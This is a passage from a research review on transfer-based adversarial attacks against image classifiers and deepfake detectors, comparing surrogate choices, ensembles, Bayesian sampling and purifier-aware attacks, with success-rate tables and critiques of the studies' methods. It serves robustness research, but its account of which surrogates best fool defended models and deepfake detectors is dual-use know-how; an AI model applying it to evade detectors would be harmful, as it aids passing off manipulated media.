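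The trade-off explains these results well, but it is easier to apply after an experiment than before one, because how much each of the two quantities matters seems to change with the dataset and the budget. An attacker who can't see the target also can't measure gradient similarity to it.

### Are robust models better surrogates?

Two studies that first appeared in late 2025 seem to disagree about robust surrogates. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, conclude that adversarially trained models make better surrogates than ordinary ones. They used adversarial training on 36 ImageNet architectures, with a training budget of 2/255 under the L-infinity norm. For the main test, they chose four small surrogates and eight larger targets, each in an ordinary and a robust version. They attacked 2,000 pictures with MIG, which combines momentum with gradients averaged over darker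 copies of the picture, and allowed a budget of 16/255. The table gives the accuracy that the targets had left, so lower numbers mean better transfer:

| Surrogate | Ordinary targets | Robust targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Robust | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Robust surrogates did better than ordinary ones, by 6 points against ordinary targets and 35 points against robust ones. Awad and colleagues also compare the two kinds of target and conclude that robust models are especially vulnerable to attacks from one another. The figures exaggerate this, because robust targets make more mistakes even without an attack. Most of the robust models labelled between 56% and 69% of unaltered pictures correctly. If the robust targets labelled 65% correctly before the attack, robust surrogates fooled them on about 80% of those pictures, and ordinary surrogates on about 26%.

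Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, found no clear relationship between a surrogate's robustness and its transfer. They ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under a strong white-box attack. They split the ranking into ten equal groups, picked one model at random from each, and used it to attack the other defended models with nine methods. For each method, the correlation between robustness and transfer was between −0.5 and 0.5.

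Only ten of the 68 models in this test served as surrogates. With so few data points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 in size to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate relationship. A correlation coefficient also measures only straight-line trends, so a rise followed by a fall can give a value near zero. Every surrogate and every target was a defended model, so the result doesn't show how defended surrogates compare with ordinary ones.

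Fenaux and colleagues made that comparison in a separate experiment, with attack budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The table shows how many percentage points the attacks added to the targets' error rate, averaged over nine methods:

| Surrogate | CIFAR-10: ordinary targets | CIFAR-10: defended targets | ImageNet: ordinary targets | ImageNet: defended targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
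| Ordinary | 71.4 | 2.5 | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| Least robust defended model | 14.7 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Median defended model | 20.9 | 9.0 | 8.2 | 4.2 |
| Most robust defended model | 22.2 | 8.3 | 7.8 | 4.4 |

The two studies agree that robust surrogates do better against defended targets, but they disagree about ordinary targets, where Awad and colleagues found a small advantage for robust surrogates and Fenaux and colleagues found a large disadvantage.

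A curve that rises and then falls can explain this disagreement if its peak moves with the attacker's budget. Awad and colleagues attacked with eight times the budget that their surrogates were trained to withstand. Fenaux and colleagues took their defended models from RobustBench, a public ranking that tests models at the same budgets that they used in their attacks. Many of their attacks probably had trouble fooling even the surrogate.

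The surrogate's training budget alone would not explain the difference. An L-infinity budget of 2/255 on an ImageNet picture allows an L2 change of up to 3, thirty times the training budget that worked best for Springer and colleagues, though the two norms aren't equivalent. By that standard, the surrogates of Awad and colleagues were clearly more than slightly robust, and they still beat ordinary ones.

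In the ImageNette results of Zhang and colleagues, adversarial training helped more at larger attack budgets. It raised the average success rate by 5 points at a budget of 4/255, by 31 points at 8/255 and by 38 points at 16/255.

For defended targets, the results of Springer and colleagues and of Fenaux and colleagues fit a different curve, in which transfer rises as the surrogate becomes robust and then levels off. That would also explain why robustness made little difference among surrogates that were all defended.

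Against ordinary CIFAR-10 targets, the most robust defended surrogate did better than the least robust one, although the falling part of the curve would suggest the opposite. This ordering is weak evidence because these were single models that may have differed in much more than robustness. A test that could settle the question would use surrogates that share an architecture and differ only in their training budget, and would attack both ordinary and defended targets at several attack budgets.

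## Do the gains hold for other architectures, data and defended targets?

Many of the highest success rates so far were against targets with the same architecture as the surrogate, and in almost every experiment the two models were trained on the same images. Real attackers often have neither advantage, and the target's owner may also have added a defence.

### Holding out one architecture

Gubri and colleagues tested whether cSGLD, which collects many networks in one training run, also helps against an architecture that the surrogate does not include. For each dataset, they picked five convolutional architectures and attacked each in turn with a surrogate built from the other four. On ImageNet, they trained each architecture in the surrogate for 135 epochs, either as one ordinary network or as a cSGLD run of three cycles. They used I-FGSM with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Each step averaged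 four gradients, one per architecture, so the attack took the same computation with either surrogate.

They also attacked every target from one architecture at a time. The first results column shows the best of these attacks with cSGLD, although an attacker could not know in advance which architecture would be best.

| Target | Best single architecture, cSGLD | Four architectures, one network each | Four architectures, cSGLD |
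|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 71.7% | 69.7% | 92.2% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 65.2% | 69.0% | 89.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 61.5% | 61.0% | 90.9% |
| MNASNet | 63.7% | 82.3% | 95.9% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 35.1% | 49.7% | 79.4% |

When the surrogate included four architectures, cSGLD raised the success rate by 13.6 to 29.9 points. One architecture with cSGLD did about as well as four ordinary networks against the first three targets, with a quarter of the training, but much worse against the two mobile networks. Using cSGLD with four architectures was far better than using either alone, so varying the weights does not replace varying the architecture. The test was a little easier than one with unrelated architectures, because ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-50 are similar and each was in the surrogate when the other was the target.

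The gains were smaller on CIFAR-10. Under the L-infinity norm, cSGLD added 7.7 to 9.9 points against the three ResNet-type targets and 4.2 against VGG16. Against VGG19 it reached 45.2%, slightly less than the 45.6% of ordinary networks. Four ordinary networks per architecture, which took four times as much training, beat cSGLD on all five targets and reached 59.1% on VGG19. Under the L2 norm, cSGLD's gains were much larger, at 15 to 35 points, but partly because the ordinary networks had weak gradients. In the architecture that Gubri and colleagues checked, 59% of these gradients were practically zero, compared with 3% for cSGLD.

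The failure on VGG19 has little to do with crossing architectures, because cSGLD also did worse when the surrogate and target were both VGG19s. Adversarial examples from a cSGLD surrogate made only of VGG19s fooled a separately trained VGG19 on 38.7% of pictures, compared with 48.6% for those from a single ordinary VGG19. It is unclear why cSGLD produced poor surrogates from this architecture.

Mixing architectures reduced transfer to these targets. Adversarial examples made with four ordinary VGG16s fooled VGG19 on 68.5% of images, 9.4 points more than those made with an ensemble of sixteen networks that also included ResNet-type designs. In the larger ensemble, three of the four gradients at each step came from networks unlike the target. Chen and colleagues described the same problem with vision transformers, where the other surrogates outweighed the one that resembled the target.

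Some architectures make poor surrogates however the attacker trains them. In L2 attacks on ImageNet, a MNASNet surrogate fooled ResNet-50 on 7.8% of pictures with cSGLD and 7.0% without it. It fooled other MNASNets on only 30.4% with cSGLD and 32.7% without. A ResNet-50 surrogate with cSGLD fooled MNASNet on 60.1% of pictures. Gubri and colleagues report that cSGLD beat a single network in 39 of 40 cross-architecture comparisons on ImageNet, but that count includes gains as small as the one from 7.0% to 7.8%.

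### Vision transformers and defended targets

All of these targets were undefended convolutional networks. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues adds vision transformers and five defences, but its perturbation budget is 16/255, four times as large. One of the defences is adversarial training, which changes the classifier itself. Purification instead cleans the image before classification. The purifier NRP uses a network trained to remove perturbations, while DiffPure adds random noise and then removes it with a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators.

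The table compares the benchmark's ensembles, which consist of ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3, with attacks that use ResNet-50 alone. One of these attacks, DRA, fine-tunes the network so that its gradients follow the distribution of real pictures in each class. Another, OPS, leaves the network unchanged and applies many random transformations and perturbations during the attack.

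| Attack, budget 16/255 | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 alone, MI-FGSM | 14.5% | 28.1% | 40.6% | 58.5% | 13.3% |
| Plain ensemble | 32.2% | 65.3% | 43.4% | 93.8% | 20.6% |
| Common weakness attack | 23.9% | 49.9% | 43.9% | 96.0% | 16.9% |
| LGV | 28.0% | 55.9% | 44.6% | 67.2% | 18.0% |
| Bayesian fine-tuning | 53.7% | 82.1% | 48.6% | 82.3% | 24.8% |
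| ResNet-50 alone, DRA | 75.3% | 86.4% | 70.8% | 86.4% | 75.3% |
| ResNet-50 alone, OPS | 90.6% | 96.3% | 60.9% | 92.5% | 88.9% |

Attacks using four convolutional networks as surrogates succeeded at least twice as often against both transformers as attacks using one, and Li and colleagues' Bayesian fine-tuning was the best ensemble method against them. But a single ResNet-50 with DRA or OPS beat every ensemble on these transformers and on two more in the benchmark, so at this budget an attacker evidently doesn't need a transformer surrogate, or more than one surrogate, to fool a transformer.

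The LGV row may understate what the method can do, because the LGV examples may come from fewer than four networks. Inception v3 is supposedly one of the surrogates, yet LGV fooled it on only 80.6% of pictures, while the plain ensemble fooled it on 99.5%.

The table's success rates for the adversarially trained target are inflated, because the benchmark counts every wrong answer as a success, including those on pictures that the target would have mislabelled anyway. Even the weakest attack in the benchmark scores 38.4% on this target. If the target mislabels 38% of the pictures without any attack, the plain ensemble fools it on about 9% of the remaining pictures, Bayesian fine-tuning on 17%, OPS on 37% and DRA on 53%. The ensembles therefore have little effect on this defence, although their uncorrected success rates are nearly 50%.

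A smaller budget also reduces transfer to transformers. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran OPS on an ordinary ResNet-50, using 500 pictures that all the systems had labelled correctly. When they reduced the budget from 16/255 to 4/255, the success rate fell from 65.0% to 8.2% against a ViT and from 67.2% to 13.0% against a Swin. OPS was still the most successful of the seven attacks they compared.

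At 4/255, nearly all adversarial examples from an ordinary surrogate failed against adversarially trained targets. Examples crafted on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 0.4% of pictures with PGD and 2.2% with the best of the seven attacks, even though the two networks share an architecture. Adversarially trained surrogates did better, as in the earlier results for robust surrogates, but PGD's average success rate between four such networks was still only 5.8%.

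Part of the reason is that these targets are hard to fool even for an attacker who can read their weights. White-box PGD succeeded on 14.2% to 42.0% of pictures, depending on the target. Wang, Zheng and colleagues therefore also divide the transfer success rate by the white-box rate on the same target:

$$\text{normalised success rate} = \frac{\text{transfer success rate}}{\text{white-box success rate on the target}}$$

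By this measure, attacks made with the ordinary ResNet-50 achieve about 1% of what a white-box attacker could against the robust ResNet-50. Attacks between robust networks average about 18%. That points to some shared weaknesses, but the paper's subtitle, *One Breach Exposes the Family*, is too strong for adversarial training at this budget.

In the same study, adding a purifier to the surrogate made attacks transfer much better to classifiers defended by purification. The study placed each of eight purifiers in front of an ordinary ResNet-50. PGD examples crafted on the bare classifier succeeded on about 16% of pictures on average. The attackers then added a purifier to their surrogate, using DDIM, a fast diffusion model, with three denoising steps. Because its output is partly random, they averaged each step of the attack over five passes. With the same budget of 4/255, the average success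 rate rose to 79%, and the rate against DiffPure was 63.6%.

However, the surrogate and the target contained the same classifier, so the attacker had to guess only the purifier. Knowing the classifier isn't enough, since attacks made with a surrogate that used a simple averaging filter instead of DDIM succeeded on only 7.4% of pictures against DiffPure. But an attacker who also had to guess the classifier would presumably succeed on fewer than 79% of pictures, and the study does not measure how many fewer.

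### When the training data differ

In early digit experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, adversarial examples transferred less well when the surrogate and the target were trained on different images. DUMB, a 2023 framework, classifies transfer attacks by whether the surrogate and the target differ in data source, architecture or class balance. In 2026 Serrano, Umlil and Thomas adapted it to deepfake detectors, which classify a picture or video as authentic or manipulated, and tested five detectors with three attacks and two datasets. According to *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026), the attacks remained effective when both the detector and the dataset differed. Adversarial training protected detectors less reliably when the dataset differed.

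A different source of data and a different class balance should not be equally serious. For an ideal classifier with two classes, the log-odds that a picture $x$ is fake split into two terms:

$$\log\frac{p(\text{fake}\mid x)}{p(\text{real}\mid x)} = \log\frac{p(x\mid \text{fake})}{p(x\mid \text{real})} + \log\frac{p(\text{fake})}{p(\text{real})}$$

Class balance affects only the last term, which does not depend on the picture. If 90% of the surrogate's training pictures are fake and the target's are evenly split, the surrogate's log-odds of "fake" are too high by 2.2 for every picture, but its gradient still points in the right direction. The only error would be in estimating when the picture had crossed the target's threshold. Training on data from a different source changes the other term, which determines the gradient's direction.

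Unlike an ideal network, a real one may learn a rare class badly if it sees few examples of it. When there are many classes, the class proportions also affect how the loss weighs one wrong label against another. Even so, finding similar pictures probably matters more for an attacker than matching the class proportions.

### Which shared properties predict transfer?

When a surrogate fails, it often differs from the target in several ways at once. To separate these differences, Mamede and colleagues trained 60 deepfake detectors, one for each combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. Three architectures were convolutional networks and three were transformers. Pretraining, an earlier round of training on another task, used either ImageNet or face recognition. Four training sets each contained one type of manipulation, such as face swapping, and the fifth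 contained all four.

They altered 2,000 manipulated pictures on each detector, with a budget of 8/255, so that the detector would classify them as authentic. They then tested the altered pictures on every other detector, which gave 3,540 ordered pairs of surrogate and target for each of two attacks. The first was AutoAttack, a standard robustness test that combines several methods. The second was a margin attack, which pushes the picture past the detector's threshold by a set margin. At each of its 100 steps, it averages over ten random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and additions of noise. Both attacks almost always fooled the surrogate itself.

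To isolate one property, Mamede and colleagues compared pairs that shared it with pairs that did not, while keeping the other properties the same. The table shows how many percentage points a shared property added to the success rate:

| What the surrogate and the target share | AutoAttack | Margin attack |
|---|---|---|
| The exact architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| The pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| The training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
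| Only the type of architecture (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

All eight differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The exact architecture mattered most for AutoAttack, while the pretraining and training data mattered most for the margin attack. An attacker who knows only the target's training data would therefore gain little from that knowledge with AutoAttack but a good deal with the margin attack.

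Mamede and colleagues suggest that networks with the same architecture respond to small changes in similar ways, while networks with the same data learn similar patterns, but they did not measure either. The random rotations and noise may force the margin attack to use patterns that come from the data instead of fine pixel details that suit one architecture. But the attacks also differ in their objectives and in how far they push past the threshold, so the experiment does not show which difference changed the ranking.

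The pretraining result matters in practice because model owners often start from a network that anyone can download. An attacker who starts from the same network gains 9 to 21 points on average without knowing anything about the owner's later training. The attacker's surrogate then shares part of the target's training history, which was usually not true of the deep ensembles and cSGLD runs in earlier experiments.

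The absolute success rates may not carry over to better detectors. On a mixture of all the manipulations, the detectors averaged an AUC of 75.3%. AUC is the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random authentic picture, so guessing gives 50%. Many of the fakes that such a detector catches may lie close to its threshold, where a small perturbation is enough to make it miss them. Mamede and colleagues also trained each combination only once and tested no defended detectors.

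### What a transfer test can show about robustness

Owners sometimes use transfer attacks to test whether a classifier is robust, but the result can be badly misleading if they use only one surrogate. With a budget of 16/255, Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled three newer networks on 6.2% of images on average. With the same budget, PGD on an adversarially trained Swin fooled the same three on about 78%. A tester with only the ResNet-50 would have wrongly concluded that the targets were robust, when the attack failed because the surrogate was poor.

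They instead take the high figure as a sign that a budget of 16/255 can damage a picture so much that most networks misclassify it, even if they share no particular weakness with the surrogate. They therefore recommend a budget of 4/255, or attacks that aim for a chosen wrong label, since general damage seldom produces one specific label. When the attacks had to produce a chosen label at 16/255, OPS succeeded on 11.7% of pictures and each of the other six on less than 2%.

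Their warning is reasonable, but these results do not show how much of the success comes from damage to the image content. The examples from the ordinary ResNet-50 had the same budget and did very little harm, so the size of the perturbation can't be the whole explanation. Making a network predict a chosen label is also harder, even when two networks share weaknesses. Showing the altered pictures to people would be a more direct test. If people still recognised the object, lost content would be an unlikely explanation for the networks' mistakes. Random noise would be a weaker control, because it lacks the structure of an adversarial perturbation.

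Testing against many surrogates deals with misleadingly low results. In the deepfake study, the average over surrogates was 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for the margin attack, which makes the detectors look fairly safe. Mamede and colleagues then counted a picture as vulnerable if at least one of its altered versions fooled the target. Write $a_{s,i}=1$ if the version of picture $i$ from surrogate $s$ succeeds, and $a_{s,i}=0$ if it fails. For $N$ pictures and a set $\mathcal{S}$ of surrogates, the two measures are

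$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{N\,|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{s\in\mathcal{S}} a_{s,i}, \qquad \text{strongest per picture} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{s\in\mathcal{S}}\, a_{s,i}$$

When they allowed every other detector as a surrogate and either attack, the second measure averaged 96.4% and was at least 63.1% for every target. A stricter version excluded surrogates that had the target's architecture or had been trained on all the manipulation types in the target's training set. That left 30 or 40 surrogates per target, and the average was still 64.5%. With AutoAttack alone, the average would have been 29.7%, so a tester needs to vary the attack as well as the surrogate.

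A low value on this measure is much better evidence of robustness than a low average, because it means even the best-matched surrogates failed. A high value is harder to interpret, because adding surrogates can raise it but never lower it. Suppose 30 surrogates each fool the target on 5% of pictures. The strongest-per-picture measure is then 5% if they all fool it on the same pictures, but 79% if their successes are independent. A tester should therefore report how many surrogates and attacks were in the pool.

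The measure is also an upper limit on what a real attacker could achieve, because it uses the target's answers to select the successful version of each picture. An attacker who can upload altered versions of a fake until one gets past the target may come close to that limit, but this requires querying the target. For an attacker with a single attempt and no idea which surrogate suits the target, the average is more realistic.

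## Does model uncertainty explain why transfer succeeds?

Gubri and colleagues argue that transfer is fundamentally related to uncertainty. This claim could mean three things, any of which could be true while the others are false. An attack might transfer better when it averages over weights that the target could have. The best surrogate might be the one closest to the true weight posterior. Or uncertainty about a particular image might predict whether its adversarial version will fool the target.

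### Does averaging over possible weights help?

The clearest evidence comes from ImageNet, where replacing one ResNet-50 with fifteen raised the success rate from 57.8% to 98.3% without using more gradients. A numerical problem inflates some results on CIFAR-10 and MNIST that look even stronger.

An attack follows the gradient of the surrogate's loss, which shrinks as the surrogate becomes more confident. With two labels and a margin $m$ in favour of the right one, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$ and its gradient is

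$$\nabla_x L = -\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}\,\nabla_x m$$

At a margin of 20, the fraction is about two billionths. The gradient may still point in a useful direction, and I-FGSM under the L-infinity norm uses only its sign, so even a tiny gradient works unless it is exactly zero. Under the L2 norm, the attack divides the gradient by its length, and software usually adds a small constant to that length to avoid dividing by zero. If the gradient is much shorter than the constant, the image barely changes. MI-FGSM is probably less affected because it rescales each gradient before adding it to the running total.

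Gubri and colleagues counted a gradient as vanished if its L2 norm was below $10^{-8}$. The table shows how often this happened on unaltered test images, and how many percentage points cSGLD raised the success rate over that of a single ordinary network with the same architecture.

| Dataset | Vanished, ordinary network | Vanished, cSGLD | Gain, I-FGSM, L2 | Gain, MI-FGSM, L2 | Gain, I-FGSM, L-infinity |
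|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.1% | 0.1% | 29.5 | 32.3 | 33.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.2% | 3.0% | 49.2 | 20.0 | 15.2 |
| MNIST | 90.6% | 11.2% | 80.5 | 16.9 | 7.0 |

On ImageNet, almost no gradients vanished and the gain was similar for all three attacks, although cSGLD also trained for longer there. On the other two datasets, most of the L2 gain disappeared once the attack used momentum. On MNIST, momentum raised the ordinary network's success rate from 17.2% to 80.7% and left cSGLD's unchanged. Momentum does not always help under L2, since it lowered the ordinary network's success rate on ImageNet. On the other two datasets, it seems to have fixed an attack that was failing for numerical reasons.

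A fair estimate of cSGLD's advantage is 15 to 20 points on CIFAR-10 and 7 to 17 on MNIST. The largest improvement that Gubri and colleagues report, 83.2 points, comes from an L2 attack between two MNIST architectures. For the same pair under the L-infinity norm, the gain is only 19.9 points. The advantage also depends on the attack. On CIFAR-10 under L2, cSGLD matched more than 15 ordinary networks with I-FGSM but only 5.6 with MI-FGSM.

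Averaging over many networks still helps after this correction, but the networks don't have to be plausible candidates for the target, since half-trained checkpoints and LGV's less accurate networks also work. Averaging stops the attack from overfitting to one network, and it can do this even when the networks don't correctly represent uncertainty about the target.

### The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo result

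If being closer to the posterior makes a surrogate better, the most accurate sampler should produce the best surrogate. The most accurate sampler is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which treats the weights as the position of a particle on a landscape where low ground has high posterior density. It gives the particle a random push, follows its path for several steps, and then decides whether to keep the new position. If run for long enough, HMC samples the posterior exactly. But it takes so much computation that, according to *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024), it is limited in practice to networks with a few hundred thousand weights.

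In an appendix, Gubri and colleagues report trying HMC on MNIST with a network that had one hidden layer of 512 units and about 407,000 weights in total. The targets had the same architecture, and the attack was I-FGSM with an L2 budget of 3 or an L-infinity budget of 0.1.

| Surrogate | Vanished gradients per network | Success, L2 | Success, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 85.6% | 2.7% | 1.2% |
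| Variational inference | 60.6% | 5.7% | 1.8% |
| One ordinary network | 77.6% | 44.2% | 58.8% |
| Fifteen ordinary networks | 77.6% | 53.1% | 68.1% |
| cSGLD | 4.6% | 99.2% | 61.8% |

The reference method for posterior sampling came last under both norms. cSGLD's large lead under L2 is mostly due to the same vanishing-gradient problem, since under L-infinity it was only 3 points ahead of one ordinary network and behind fifteen.

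Vanishing gradients may have contributed to HMC's failure too, but they can't explain it by themselves. HMC's gradients vanished only slightly more often than the ordinary network's, yet attacks made with the ordinary network fooled the target on 58.8% of pictures under L-infinity. HMC's gradients may have been exactly zero where the ordinary network's were only tiny. But about 14% of HMC's gradients were still large enough to use, and the attack succeeded on less than 3% of pictures.

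The sampler may have been at fault. The share of vanished gradients had a standard deviation of 2.84 percentage points across the ordinary networks, but 0.02 points, or two images in 10,000, across the HMC samples. Independent samples from a broad posterior would be unlikely to vary so little, so the HMC surrogate may have consisted of minor variations of one network.

The settings make this plausible. Gubri and colleagues used the code and settings of Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, who list 750 samples for a network of this design, with 10 steps of size 0.005 between samples. For a single weight with a bell-shaped posterior of standard deviation $\sigma$ and a push $p$ of typical size 1, the particle swings like a pendulum:

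$$w_{\text{new}} = w\cos\frac{t}{\sigma} + \sigma p\,\sin\frac{t}{\sigma}, \qquad t = 10 \times 0.005 = 0.05$$

If $\sigma = 1$, the correlation between successive samples is 0.999, and between the first and last of the 750 samples it is still about 0.39. The chain moves faster along directions that the data constrain tightly, and the software may have adjusted the step size, so this calculation shows only that slow mixing is a real possibility. These networks' accuracy also suggests a problem. Feng and colleagues re-examined the HMC networks of Carbone and colleagues and measured 95.9% accuracy on ordinary MNIST digits, while Gubri's ordinary networks of this design reached 98.4%.

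A mismatch between the prior and the target's weight decay could have worsened the problem, because a wide prior allows large weights, which produce large logits and therefore vanishing gradients. If each weight had a prior standard deviation of 1, the untrained network's logits would have a standard deviation of about 150 on a typical MNIST digit. A gap of 150 between two logits corresponds to a probability of $e^{-150}$, which rounds to zero in standard 32-bit arithmetic. With MNIST's 60,000 training images, a weight decay of 0.0001 would imply a prior standard deviation of 0.41 and logits with a standard deviation of about 25.

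Even perfect posterior samples might be poor surrogates, because they can differ from trained networks in ways that matter to an attacker. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues describe one such difference in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021). The border pixels of MNIST are always black, so the training data contain no information about the weights attached to them. Ordinary training with weight decay shrinks these weights towards zero, but in posterior samples they stay as random as under the prior. An attack on a posterior sample would use part of its L2 budget on border pixels that the target nearly ignores. This can't explain the failure under L-infinity, where changing one pixel doesn't limit how much the others can change.

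Another study from the same group, *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021), measured how far trained networks are from the posterior in general by running HMC on modern architectures with far more computation than usual. Deep ensembles made different predictions from HMC, but they were about as close to it as ordinary stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, and closer than variational inference. Closeness to the posterior therefore gives no clear reason to prefer Langevin samples to a deep ensemble.

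The HMC result leaves open whether better posterior samples transfer better, because the samples may have been bad and the gradients unusable. But no other experiment supports the idea, and the success of half-trained checkpoints counts against it. A proper test would run several independent HMC chains with a prior that matches the target's weight decay, and would attack the logits directly so that high confidence doesn't make the gradient vanish. Feng and colleagues have shown that HMC can produce good networks at this scale. Their four-layer convolutional networks reached 99.3% accuracy on MNIST, and direct attacks reduced this to 0.6%. The researchers did not test whether those adversarial examples also fooled ordinary networks.

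### Do gradients cancel out under the posterior?

Carbone and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from Bayesian averaging. They argue that the average gradient over the posterior is zero, so an attacker who averages over posterior samples has no direction to follow. Their theorem concerns a very large network trained on unlimited data:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(w \mid D)}\big[\nabla_x L(x, w)\big] = 0$$

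The proof assumes that real pictures occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. A network that has learned the task perfectly has zero loss everywhere on this surface, so its loss can rise only in directions that lead off it. The networks in the posterior all give the same outputs on the surface but can differ elsewhere. For each network whose loss rises when the picture moves off the surface one way, another network fits the data equally well and has the opposite gradient at that picture. If the prior gives the two networks equal probability, their gradients cancel.

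The argument has a gap because a mirror-image network can exist without cancellation. Two networks can have the same posterior density while one belongs to a much larger family of similar networks, and cancellation requires the mirror-image families to be equally large as well. Image classifiers also share an architecture and a training method, which could easily favour some directions over others.

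If gradients did cancel in practice, transfer would be close to impossible. A follow-up, *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022), makes this clearer because its guarantee for the posterior holds even if every sampled network is vulnerable on its own. Each network would then have adversarial examples, but a perturbation that fooled one would not tend to fool the others. Ensemble attacks succeed between independently trained networks, which rules this out for ordinary training, though not for the idealised posterior in the theorem.

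Carbone and colleagues supported the theorem with experiments on MNIST and on small pictures of clothing. They attacked HMC networks on 500 MNIST digits with an L-infinity budget of 0.1, averaging gradients over 250 samples. Accuracy was 96.0% under FGSM and 97.0% under PGD, but 85.0% under random noise of the same size. They took this as a sign of robustness, but a gradient attack that does less harm than random noise is more likely to be broken. If the gradient were exactly zero, its sign would also be zero and FGSM would return the picture unchanged. The 96.0% accuracy under FGSM is almost exactly the accuracy of these networks on unaltered digits.

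Feng and colleagues found three faults in the code. Large logits caused a numerical overflow, which set the gradient to zero for many pictures. The attack also averaged the networks' gradients instead of computing the gradient of their averaged prediction, which made it weaker. Finally, the code converted logits into probabilities twice, so with ten labels, a network that was 100% confident counted as only 23% confident, because $e/(e+9) \approx 0.23$. After Feng and colleagues corrected the faults and used a 40-step PGD, accuracy fell to 2.2%. They dispute the experiments but not the theorem.

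The overflow may also have occurred in the transfer experiments. The double conversion is in the attack code, and Gubri and colleagues used different attack software. But they trained their networks with Carbone's code, and the large logits come from the networks.

Gubri and colleagues had already questioned the cancellation explanation. On HMC networks, 85.61% of gradients vanished before averaging and 85.62% after, so averaging caused almost none of the vanishing. Variational inference was a partial exception, since averaging raised the share from 60.6% to 82.0% in the small network. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, only a few of the variational inference gradients vanished. This is good evidence that confidence causes most of the vanishing, but the measurement could not have detected ordinary cancellation. Averaging fifteen unrelated gradients shortens them by a factor of about $\sqrt{15} \approx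 4$, which rarely takes a gradient of normal length below $10^{-8}$. This shortening also does little harm to an attack that uses only the gradient's signs.

### Rival explanations

Uncertainty about the target's weights explains why an attack on one network may fail on another, but not why it ever succeeds. An attacker would be just as uncertain if the surrogate and target had nothing in common, yet the attack would never work. Explaining transfer therefore also requires explaining why the two networks' weaknesses overlap.

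Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed a candidate explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They altered each training picture so that a network classified it as some other class, then relabeled it as that class. The new labels looked wrong to people, yet networks trained only on these pictures classified ordinary test pictures far better than chance. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that help to predict the label, which are the non-robust features from the discussion of early stopping. Networks trained on similar data learn many of the same patterns, and a perturbation that exploits a shared pattern can fool all the networks that learned it. Ilyas and colleagues also found that architectures that learned better from pictures altered with a ResNet-50 were easier to fool with a ResNet-50 surrogate.

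Demontis, Melis and colleagues look at the same overlap through gradients in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2019). Suppose the attacker takes one small step of length $\varepsilon$ along the surrogate's gradient $g_s$. If $g_t$ is the target's gradient, the target's loss rises by about

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{g_s^\top g_t}{\|g_s\|_2} = \varepsilon\,\|g_t\|_2\,\cos(g_s, g_t)$$

The attack works well if the target is sensitive to small input changes and if the surrogate's and target's gradients point the same way. Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, the surrogate's complexity, because a strongly regularised model has a smoother loss and gives the attack a more stable direction. Gradient alignment can't be the whole explanation, since the cosine similarity between two models' gradients stays the same when they swap roles, but the transfer rate often changes. For example, adversarial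 examples made on ResNet-50 fooled MNASNet far more often than the reverse.

Averaging over networks and aligning gradients are not really competing explanations, as a simple model shows. Let every network's gradient be the sum of a shared part of length 1 and a private part of length 3, with all the private parts perpendicular to one another and to the shared part. The cosine between the average gradient of $n$ surrogates and the target's gradient is then

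$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+9/n}\,\sqrt{1+9}}$$

The cosine is 0.10 for one surrogate, 0.19 for five, 0.25 for fifteen and at most 0.32 for any number. Averaging improves the alignment because it removes the private parts, which represent the attacker's uncertainty. The limit depends only on the size of the shared part, and without a shared part the cosine would be zero no matter how many networks the attacker trained.

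Flatness is a more serious rival explanation, because it improves surrogates that contain only one network. Training with a large SAM radius nearly doubled the success rate of adversarial examples transferred from one ResNet-50 to another. A single set of weights can't represent a spread of possible targets, so Bayesian uncertainty has no direct role in this result.

The fine-tuning method of Li, Guo and colleagues looks like good evidence for the Bayesian view, because it makes the surrogate "more Bayesian" and transfers very well. But their objective, the average loss over random draws around the centre $\hat w$, also rewards flatness. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at $\hat w$, then for small $\sigma$

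$$\mathbb{E}_{e \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[L(\hat w + e)\big] \approx L(\hat w) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

The last term adds up the curvature in every direction, a standard measure of sharpness. Moving the centre to make a Gaussian posterior fit the data better is therefore almost the same as looking for a flat region, so the method's success doesn't show which explanation is right. To find out, the attacker would have to switch the fine-tuning and the random sampling on and off separately.

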